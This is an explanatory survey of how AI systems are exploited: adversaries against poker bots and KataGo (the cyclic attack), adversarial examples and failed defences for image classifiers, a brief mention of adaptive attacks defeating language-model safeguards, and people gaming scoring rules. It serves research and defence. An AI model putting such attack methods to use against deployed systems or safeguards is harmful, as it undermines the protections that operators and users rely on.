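Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better against Cepheus than Polaris 2008 did, but was almost twice as exploitable. Polaris 2008 had narrowly beaten human professionals in a public match, although a best response would have won 0.235 big blinds per hand from it. Professionals consider 0.05 a good margin. Luck also makes match results imprecise. After 100,000 ordinary hands, the uncertainty is about 0.031 big blinds per hand either way, which is more than Cepheus's advantage over any program in the table.

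A strategy built for the worst case can still do well against ordinary players. Visitors to the Cepheus website lost an average of 0.170 big blinds per hand. Bowling and colleagues ranked the 821 most active usernames by their results in half of their hands. They then measured each group's losses on the other half, so that lucky players would not count as strong ones. Even the top fifth lost 0.087 big blinds per hand. People evidently make mistakes that lose against an equilibrium strategy, unlike most of the artificial opponents in Caen and colleagues' six-card game.

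### Worse than folding every hand

In no-limit hold'em, players choose how much to bet, which makes the game far too large for a calculation like the one behind Cepheus. The leading programs of 2016 solved a much smaller game instead. They grouped similar hands, allowed only a few bet sizes and used CFR to find a near-equilibrium for the simplified game. During play, they matched each situation to the most similar one they had solved.

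Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested such programs with an opponent called *local best response*. It has full access to the program's strategy and works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, treat every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the program's actions, multiply the probability of each pair by how often the program would act that way with those cards, then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
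3. For each possible reply, calculate the expected winnings on the assumption that nobody bets again after the program has responded.
4. Choose the reply with the highest expected winnings, or fold if none is positive.

For example, if the pot holds 6 big blinds, calling costs 2 and the hand has a 40% chance of winning, calling is worth 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 big blinds. Local best response looks only one action ahead, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

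Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, and had lost to their main rivals by less than 0.02 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 4.02 big blinds per hand from Slumbot and 3.30 from Act1, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition but was more exploitable. Lisý and Bowling didn't test the winner, but expected it to be highly exploitable too.

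Much of the programs' weakness came from treating different hands as the same. Local best response, which used its exact cards, could exploit them heavily even with bet sizes they had almost certainly prepared for. Another program distinguished every hand but had prepared for only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost 0.54 big blinds per hand to it when using those sizes, but won 2.40 per hand with a wider choice.

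These results do not mean that a human player could have won four big blinds per hand from Slumbot. Local best response requires knowledge of how the program would play every hand it might hold, and an opponent at the table sees only how it plays the cards it has. However, an exploiter with a copy of the program would have that knowledge.

DeepStack, a no-limit poker program from the same period, was built to avoid these weaknesses. As Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) explain in *DeepStack*, the program solves part of the game afresh at each decision, starting from the actual cards and bets. It looks a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of what follows. They prove that accurate enough estimates and enough computation can make this method's exploitability as small as desired. To play at human speed, however, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes in its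 calculations, and the proof doesn't cover that shortcut.

Local best response lost to DeepStack by at least 0.35 big blinds per hand in all four settings the researchers tried, including two with 56 bet sizes. This is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the glaring flaws of its predecessors, but it doesn't put a limit on how much DeepStack could lose, as the bound for Cepheus does. Local best response had also lost to the program with few bet sizes when confined to those sizes, although a full best response under the same restriction would have won 0.09 big blinds per hand. Moravčík and colleagues accept that the result does not prove DeepStack flawless and that a more sophisticated search might find a flaw.

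### A blind spot in superhuman Go

Go involves no luck or hidden information. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a group of stones is captured when the opponent occupies every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. Searching more positions makes it stronger, and at a few thousand per move it plays well above the level of the best humans.

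Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. KataGo was frozen, so it could not learn from its defeats. The adversary could feed any position to KataGo's network and get the output, but it had no access to the network's weights. It started from random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions with more search as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

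The first adversary found a trick that made KataGo pass too early and lose on a technicality of the scoring rules. The trick worked almost every time against KataGo without search. The researchers blocked it with a hand-written rule and trained again. The new adversary found what they call the cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

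This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. It can still beat KataGo, which can beat any human, because it has learned to exploit one particular error that KataGo makes and amateurs don't. A ranking of players from strongest to weakest is therefore a poor guide to who can beat whom.

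People can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Others have since used the same idea against several other strong Go programs.

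### Three attempts at a defence

Any competent Go player can learn to protect a ring of stones, so it seemed likely that KataGo could too. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

The developer of KataGo had already tried one of them. From December 2022, a small share of its practice games began from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way, and the original adversary stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against the improved KataGo. Its win rate rose from 0% back to 92%, though the attack changed only slightly. The extra training took 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. They also found an unrelated flaw. A different adversary got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games against a version searching 512 positions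 per move. KataGo's developer added both attacks to the training positions in February 2024, but another cyclic adversary beat the version from May 2024.

Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The final KataGo rarely lost to the adversaries it had trained against. But the last adversary, trained against this final KataGo, won 42% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Training that adversary took 26% as much computing power as training KataGo.

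The remaining idea was that the weakness came from the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might misjudge a ring of stones that stretches across it. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top professionals but lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it.

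| Defended program, searching 65,536 positions per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---:|
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on attack positions | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the real cause is learning through self-play. A program that plays only against a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same strength and blind spots. If neither copy tries to surround a ring, neither loses games by misjudging one, and both can learn a way of assessing groups that works in all their own games but fails on rings. They reached this explanation by eliminating others, and they do not rule out that a much larger transformer or some other design would solve the problem.

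Self-play alone can't explain KataGo's weakness, because Cepheus also learned from self-play. Cepheus's algorithm, CFR+, goes through every decision point in the game in every round of training, including those that sensible players would never reach. Go has far too many positions for that. KataGo learns from the positions that come up in its practice games, and an adversary can steer play towards positions it hasn't practised.

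The defences did help. Training against a fixed attack took little computing power and nearly always worked. In the automated arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. New attacks also tended to fail when the defended program searched more deeply. One adversary, trained with less than 5% of the final KataGo's computing power, won 81% of games when its opponent searched 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. The undefended KataGo had lost 72% of games while searching 10 million positions per move, so the 56% and 42% in the table are an improvement, even with about 150 times less search.

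But a program that loses 42% of the time to an opponent weaker than an amateur would hardly seem secure to someone staking money on a game. Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make KataGo impractical to exploit. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results do not settle whether later training has achieved this.

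### Newer programs in games with hidden pieces

Stratego is a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces without showing the opponent what they are. There are more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements, too many for the methods that worked in poker. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) present Ataraxos, which they describe as the first superhuman Stratego program. It learned by self-play, and during a game it guesses at the hidden pieces, plays out possible continuations and adjusts its choice of move.

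Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The conditions favoured the human more than in most such matches. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned an extra $100 for each win. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

DeepNash, an earlier program built by DeepMind, shows why such conditions matter. It won 42 of 50 counted games on a Stratego website in 2022. According to Sokota and colleagues, its opponents there were far from the top level and did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won.

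Sokota and colleagues also built a version for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces per side and involves more luck. Before adding search, they tested it over 50 games against each of three leading players.

| Opponent in Barrage Stratego | Program's wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Axel Hangg, no search | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot, no search | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer, no search | 26 | 21 | 3 |
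| Pim Niemeijer, with search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The 26–21 result against Niemeijer is weak evidence that the program is the better player, since it would do at least that well about 28% of the time if the two were equally good. It would do as well as the later 31–14 result only about 1% of the time. By then Niemeijer had played 50 games against a closely related version, so if practice had shown him a reliable weakness, he should have done better the second time.

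All these results come from matches. A champion looking for weaknesses is a much better test than an unsuspecting visitor to a website, but Niemeijer played only 20 games of the full version of Stratego, while the cyclic adversary in Go trained for the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on one graphics processor. People had played KataGo for years before a trained adversary exposed its problem with rings. Sokota and colleagues noticed during development that a program whose play became predictable too early was often easy to exploit, and they adjusted the training to prevent this. The natural next test would be to freeze Ataraxos and train an adversary against it. Its code is public, and training it cost less than $8,000.

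Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm (2025) likewise claim superhuman play for Obscuro, their program for Fog of War chess, a variant that hides much of the opponent's position. Superhuman means better than human players, so even winning every match against them would not establish a limit on how much an opponent could exploit the program.

### Occasional and reliable wins

People still win individual games against nearly all these programs, but usually not in a way they can repeat. DeepStack played 33 professional poker players, 11 of whom completed a match of 3,000 hands. Three of the 11 finished ahead, and the most successful won about 0.5 big blinds per hand, or about 1,500 in total. Moravčík and colleagues then used a statistical method to remove much of the luck of the cards. On the adjusted results, all 11 were behind DeepStack, 10 of them by a clear margin. The exception was the most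 successful player, who was an estimated 0.07 big blinds per hand behind. That estimate is too uncertain to show who was better, so his winnings are no reason to expect him to win another match.

Niemeijer's victories in Stratego are similar. Strong players have to bluff and take risks, so the better player loses fairly often. He won 14 of his last 50 games of Barrage but lost more than he won.

The expert who beat KataGo had a method, which neither the poker professionals nor Niemeijer found. It worked in more than nine games out of ten, other people could learn it, and KataGo's strength in normal play did not protect against it. A method like this may first appear as a few odd wins. When Wang and colleagues tested their adversary against Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program that it had not played in training, it won only 6.1% of games. It kept predicting that Leela Zero would reply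 as KataGo would. The human expert understood the idea behind the attack and could adapt it, and he beat Leela Zero even when the program searched 100,000 positions per move.

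## Why can learned classifiers be fooled, and how far can they be hardened?

Image classifiers are much easier to attack than KataGo. Someone with a copy of an ordinary classifier can make it mislabel almost any photograph by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the calculation usually takes seconds at most. Researchers call these altered inputs *adversarial examples*.

### Small changes that add up

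Take a classifier that multiplies each of a picture's 10,000 brightness values by a weight and adds up the results. It answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An adversary may change each value by up to $e = 0.01$, a hundredth of the range. He raises the values with positive weights and lowers the others, so that every change pushes the score upwards. The total shift is $e$ times the sum of the absolute weights:

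$$e\sum_i |w_i| = 0.01 \times (10{,}000 \times 0.01) = 1$$

An adversary's changes to a picture of a dog raise its score from −0.6 to +0.4, and the classifier calls it a cat. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.01, a hundredth as much. A classifier can therefore cope well with a grainy camera and still fail against an adversary.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks fail for the same reason. Designers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. An adversary calculates the network's *gradient*, which shows how a slight change in each pixel would affect the network's error, and then changes every pixel by $e$ in whichever direction increases the error. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a network that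 misread only about 1% of handwritten digits. With changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range, which leave the digits easy for people to read, the network misread 89.4%.

The success of such a crude method is evidence for the linear explanation, but later work has challenged that explanation. In many networks, the output is exactly linear within each small region of inputs and changes slope at the border with the next. If the explanation held strictly, a picture and its altered version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the slope changes more often in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This rules out the strict version of the explanation, but a looser one could still be true, since small changes can keep pushing the output the same way across many borders.

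A shift of 1 also matters only if scores are usually close to the threshold. They may not be, because ordinary evidence adds up over 10,000 inputs too, and could give a linear classifier scores in the hundreds. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) instead attributes adversarial examples to a boundary between classes that runs unnecessarily close to the data.

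In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the cause lies in the data. They say images contain faint patterns, which they call *non-robust features*, that help to predict the label but mean nothing to people and are easy for an adversary to overwrite. In one experiment, they altered images slightly so that a network mistook a dog, for example, for a cat. They labelled the altered image "cat" and trained a new network only on images altered and relabelled in this way. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network did well above chance on ordinary photographs, so the faint cat patterns must have carried some real information about cats.

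*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these patterns are, arguing that really useful features should also support other kinds of learning. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples do not use such patterns and instead exploit quirks of one particular network. The dispute matters in practice because fixing a quirk need not reduce accuracy, but a network that learns to ignore fragile patterns may make more mistakes on ordinary images.

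### Training on attacked images

The most successful defence is *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from images that an attack has already altered. As a formula, the designer looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le e} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label and $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$. The change $\delta$ may alter each value of the image by at most $e$. The loss $L$ is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The adversary's part is the maximum inside the brackets, the most damaging change to each image. The designer's part is the minimum outside, the weights that make the average damage as small as possible. In practice, training alternates between the two:

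1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a small random change to each.
2. Calculate the gradient and move every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss. If a value has moved further than $e$ from the original, bring it back to the limit.
3. Repeat step 2, often ten times.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.
5. Take the next batch and attack it afresh, because the network has changed.

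Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version of adversarial training with a single attack step, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped. Ten attack steps give better protection, but *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that each round of training then takes about nine times as much compute.

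Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. The search in step 2 finds a damaging change but may miss the worst one, and an adversary with a copy of the finished network can search for longer.

### Defences that later failed

Many other proposed defences looked strong only because they were tested with weak attacks. For example, a defence might round every brightness value before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to the image then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows the gradient fails. But images that fool the network still exist, and an adversary who knows about the rounding can find them by replacing it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.

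*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, and attacks built for each one defeated six completely and the seventh in part. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) then defeated thirteen more, even though several of the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. It recommends treating a test against an attacker who is unaware of the defence only as a sanity check. It adds that an attack adapted to a defence should do much better than one that ignores it, so if the two do equally well, the adaptive attack is probably poor.

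In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attackers had defeated 12 published safeguards for language models, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard meant to make claims about the robustness of image classifiers comparable. Its standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks on every image and counts the image as safe only if all four fail. Testing attacks separately can overstate a classifier's accuracy. If two attacks each fool it on 40% of images, with no overlap, each test shows 60% accuracy, but the classifier withstands both attacks on only 20% of images.

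Four of the listed defences, published in 2019 and 2020, classify about nine out of ten unaltered images correctly but no more than 1.35% under attack. AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. One defence scored 71.28% against it but 64.20% after a further attack used images designed to fool a related network. Another fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. RobustBench therefore also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated. It restricts the kinds of classifier it accepts because a fully adaptive test takes a great deal of time and cannot be standardised.

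### The best results so far

The RobustBench contest with the most entries uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Each picture has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures that a classifier still gets right under attack.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
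|---|---:|---:|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best listed in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best listed in April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Bartoldson and colleagues built the leading classifier in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, still ranks it first. The second-ranked classifier scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its defence reduced this to 73.10%. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% accuracy on unaltered pictures in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They ran AutoAttack themselves, and the April 2026 leaderboard does not include their classifier.

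These are large gains over an undefended network, which gets nothing right under attack. But the best classifiers still fail on about a quarter of the pictures, even with only ten classes and changes to each pixel limited to about 3% of its range. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, the best robust accuracy listed on RobustBench is 42.66%, compared with 75.22% on unaltered pictures. Larger networks and more data have helped with full-sized photographs. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the previous record on ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes, by 11.4 percentage points.

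Robust classifiers also tend to do worse on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's adversarially trained classifiers with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. Classifiers trained to resist attacks within the usual limits on changes to each pixel were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images from CIFAR-10, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. Bunzel approximated about half of the baselines from related designs. With exact matches alone, the gaps are 7.9, 14.0 and 8.5 points. An organisation that rarely meets an adversary might reasonably decide that the protection is not worth the extra mistakes on ordinary images.

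### How people do on the same images

People also misclassify some attacked pictures. Three members of Bartoldson's team correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their classifier. If they had also recognised the 7,371 pictures that the classifier got right, their accuracy on the whole set would have been 90.46%, compared with 73.71% for the classifier.

Some of the remaining gap to 100% comes from the test itself, because Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the attacked pictures no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of these, the classifier and most of the judges agreed on what the altered picture showed, as with a picture labelled "horse" that no longer looks like one. Without the 727 pictures, the classifier's robust accuracy is 79.49% and estimated human accuracy is 96.46%.

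Both estimates of human performance are rough. They count every picture that nobody checked as a correct answer. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might have lowered their scores further. There were only three judges, all members of the research team, so the estimates may not hold for other people.

Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from training runs of different sizes to predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful processors available at the time. The forecast covers one family of networks, and a better training method or design could change it.

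Robust accuracy measures resistance to small changes, which is only one part of seeing as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, on each of which two of four robust classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' answers. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because exactly one of the two classifiers matched each person's choice. A better test used 17 other robust classifiers that weren't involved in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

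### A guarantee from random noise

A robust accuracy of 73.71% is only an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it. *Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee against every attack within a certain distance. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the standard version in 2019. The method makes many copies of the input, adds independent bell-curve noise to every value of each copy, and has an ordinary classifier label them all. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

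Suppose the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, no change smaller than the following radius can alter the answer:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a bell curve has a share $p$ of its area. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so

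$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$$

The formula assumes that the underlying classifier behaves as badly as it could. When the adversary alters the image, he moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction of movement, with 90% of the cloud on the near side. The cloud's centre is then 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, or 0.64 in brightness units. The answer holds until the adversary moves the cloud that far, because more than half of it is still on the near side. Any other classifier with the same probabilities is at least as hard to fool, so the guarantee does not depend on how the network works inside.

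The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An adversary who alters one value would have to change it by at least 0.64, which is most of the brightness range. But if all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture change equally, a radius of 0.64 allows a change of just under 3/255 each. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74, well outside that radius. The allowed change per value shrinks further in larger images. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test photographs as correctly classified within a radius of 0.5. At the usual resolution, that radius allows an equal change of only a third of one brightness step per value. Avrim Blum and colleagues argued in 2020 that, for large images, noise strong enough to guarantee a useful limit on every pixel would obscure the picture.

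The certificate guarantees that the answer will stay the same, but that answer may be wrong. It doesn't cover a rotated picture, a sticker on the photographed object or a completely different picture chosen by the adversary, unless the change falls within the radius. The guarantee is also statistical, because the probabilities are estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% risk that a certificate was wrong.

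Other methods directly prove how accurate a classifier remains when the change to each pixel is limited. The RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 includes one such classifier, with a provable accuracy of 32.24% against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Attacks have reduced its measured accuracy to 32.64%, so its true worst-case accuracy is known almost exactly. However, it gets only 44.73% of unaltered pictures right.

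### What theory says about the limits

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2018 that accuracy and robustness can conflict. In an example of their result, each case belongs to one of two classes and comes with one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak ones. Each weak clue is a number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. A single weak clue is right only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is right 99.9%.

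An adversary who can shift each number by 0.06 can make the weak clues look exactly like those of the other class. Any classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered cases therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate in both conditions. No amount of data or computing power would remove the need to choose between the two.

The proof assumes that the adversary can reverse clues that the most accurate classifier needs. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that common image sets don't seem to meet this condition. Any two CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes differ in at least one pixel value by 0.21 or more of the brightness range, while the usual attack may change each value by at most 0.031. A classifier could therefore in principle be both accurate and robust on all of these pictures.

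Wu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that much of the conflict between accuracy and robustness in practice comes from a shortage of data. When trained only on the original CIFAR-10 pictures, one of their networks was 77% accurate on unaltered pictures and 57% accurate under a common attack. When 90% of the training mix was computer-generated pictures, it reached 94% and 74%. Yet the pictures that Bartoldson's judges misread suggest that some conflict remains. If a permitted change makes a picture of a horse look like something else to people, a classifier that gives the same answer as they do will be marked wrong.

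Other results rely on *concentration of measure*, a property of spaces with many dimensions. Suppose the inputs form a bell-curve cloud in 10,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Two typical points are about 141 apart, but if a classifier makes mistakes on 1% of the cloud, at least half of all points lie within 2.33 of a mistake and at least 99% lie within 4.65, wherever the mistakes are. Ali Shafahi and colleagues were among those who proved limits of this kind in 2018. The limits apply to any classifier, including a person.

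The limits assume that the data are spread through the space in roughly this way and that the classifier makes some mistakes. But photographs occupy only a tiny, irregular part of the space of possible images. In 2019, Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated how strongly common image sets are concentrated and found that concentration explains only part of the vulnerability of existing classifiers. Better classifiers should be able to reduce the rest.

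Even if a robust classifier exists, finding it may take too much computation. In 2018, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues described tasks for which an ordinary accurate classifier is easy to learn and a modest number of examples is enough, in principle, to identify a robust one. But learning the robust one would take exponentially long for any algorithm that works from statistical averages of the data, as many standard learning methods do. They constructed these tasks for the proof, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs is hard in the same way. Limited computing power can also limit the attacker. In 2019, Sanjam Garg and colleagues constructed tasks in which some change to the input will always fool the classifier, but finding it is too hard for any realistic adversary.

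## What happens when people game the rules that score them?

Someone who doctors a photograph to fool a classifier wants it to make a mistake. People who apply for loans, jobs or benefits usually want to be approved, and many of them deserve to be. If they know what a scoring rule measures, both qualified and unqualified applicants have a reason to raise their scores. A rule designed to be hard to game can therefore also burden the qualified applicants it is supposed to accept.

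### A published cutoff

The standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). A decision-maker publishes a rule, people who know the rule pay to change their measured features, and the decision-maker then applies the rule to the changed features. Let $f(z)$ be 1 if the rule accepts someone with features $z$ and 0 if it rejects them, and let $c(x,z)$ be the cost of changing from $x$ to $z$. If acceptance is worth 1, a person who starts at $x$ moves to

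$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_z \,\{\, f(z) - c(x,z) \,\}$$

$\Delta(x)$ is the person's best response to the rule $f$. Anyone the rule already accepts changes nothing. The decision-maker wants $f(\Delta(x))$ to be the right answer for as many people as possible.

Suppose 1,000 applicants take an exam, with true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with a true score of 60 or more are qualified. Each extra point takes a tenth of the effort that passing is worth, so nobody will add more than ten. If the examiners publish a cutoff of 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more passes. That lets in 100 unqualified people along with the 400 qualified ones, and accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

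A cutoff of 70 restores accuracy, because only people with a true score of at least 60 find it worth reaching. But the 100 qualified applicants between 60 and 70 must now pay for a pass they would have received for free in an honest system. They pay 0.5 each on average, and someone at exactly 60 pays as much as the pass is worth. Applicants spend 50 in total under either cutoff, but raising it from 60 to 70 shifts that spending from unqualified people to qualified ones.

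In 2019, Smitha Milli and colleagues named this loss to qualified people the *social burden* and showed that raising a cutoff to improve accuracy also increases it. The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose each extra point costs 0.2 for applicants who can't afford a tutor who teaches exam tricks. They will raise their scores by at most five points, so a cutoff of 70 shuts out those with true scores between 60 and 65. A cutoff of 65 would be right for them, but it would also admit unqualified people with true scores as low as 55 from the group that can raise its scores more easily, so no single cutoff is right for both groups.

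The example is easy to solve because it has one score and simple costs. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every large case. They also gave an efficient method for *separable* costs, where the cost of a change is a value for the new features minus a value for the old ones. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) notes that the best rule for such costs is always a threshold, like the cutoff of 70.

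### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The better-known wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her version is too strong as a general rule. In the exam with equal costs, the score is a target, yet a cutoff of 70 still separates qualified from unqualified people perfectly. However, the score can no longer rank the 100 people who have all moved to exactly 70.

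David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four versions of Goodhart's law in 2018. In the regressional version, choosing the highest scores also favors scores that were raised by error. In the extremal version, the relationship between the measure and the goal holds over the ordinary range but fails far outside it. Neither of these versions requires an adversary. In the causal version, the measure accompanies the goal but doesn't produce it, so raising the measure does nothing for the goal. In the adversarial version, other people with their own aims learn what scores well and supply it.

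People who game a scoring rule usually exploit a measure that is correlated with the outcome but doesn't cause it. If high earners make more phone calls, for example, a lender can use calls to estimate income, but applicants could then make more calls to look richer without earning any more.

### Rewarding improvement

An exam candidate can raise their score by learning tricks or by learning the subject, but only learning the subject makes them more qualified. If both raise the score equally and tricks take less effort, everyone who faces a single test will choose tricks. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) report in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* that earlier work found no way to prevent this in a one-off decision without outside help, such as a subsidy for studying.

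The obvious remedy is to measure things that people can raise only by acquiring the quality the score is meant to capture. To do that, the designer has to know which features cause the outcome and which are only correlated with it. John Miller and colleagues showed in 2020 that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out cause and effect from data.

A stricter cutoff can also help if studying costs more than cheating but works better, as Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) show in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*. Suppose passing is worth 1. Cheating costs 0.1 and adds between 0 and 10 points, all equally likely, while studying costs 0.3 and adds between 0 and 20. Someone two points short of the cutoff passes 80% of the time by cheating and 90% by studying, so after costs, cheating is worth 0.7 and studying 0.6. If the cutoff rises by six points,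 the chances fall to 20% and 60%, so cheating is worth 0.1 and studying 0.3. But raising the cutoff can also discourage studying. Someone 10 points short of the old cutoff would have studied, but at 16 points short they give up.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh assume that the institution knows these costs and chances and that everyone who chooses to improve becomes qualified. They tested the model on simulated behaviour, using score distributions from American credit data. In these simulations, an institution that equalised acceptance rates between two groups without anticipating how people would respond sometimes gave the disadvantaged group less reason to improve. An institution that anticipated these responses could meet the same fairness standard and preserve that group's incentive to improve.

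Screening people in several stages can make honest learning less work than tricks, because knowledge lasts while tricks have to be repeated. For example, someone might need ten extra points every year. Tricks take 0.1 units of effort per point, or 1 unit a year. Learning takes 0.2 units per point, and 10% of what the person learns fades each year. Learning therefore takes 2 units in the first year but only 0.2 a year after that, to replace the forgotten point, so it takes less effort in total from the third year on. If 60% faded each year, relearning would take 1.2 units a year, and tricks would always take less effort.

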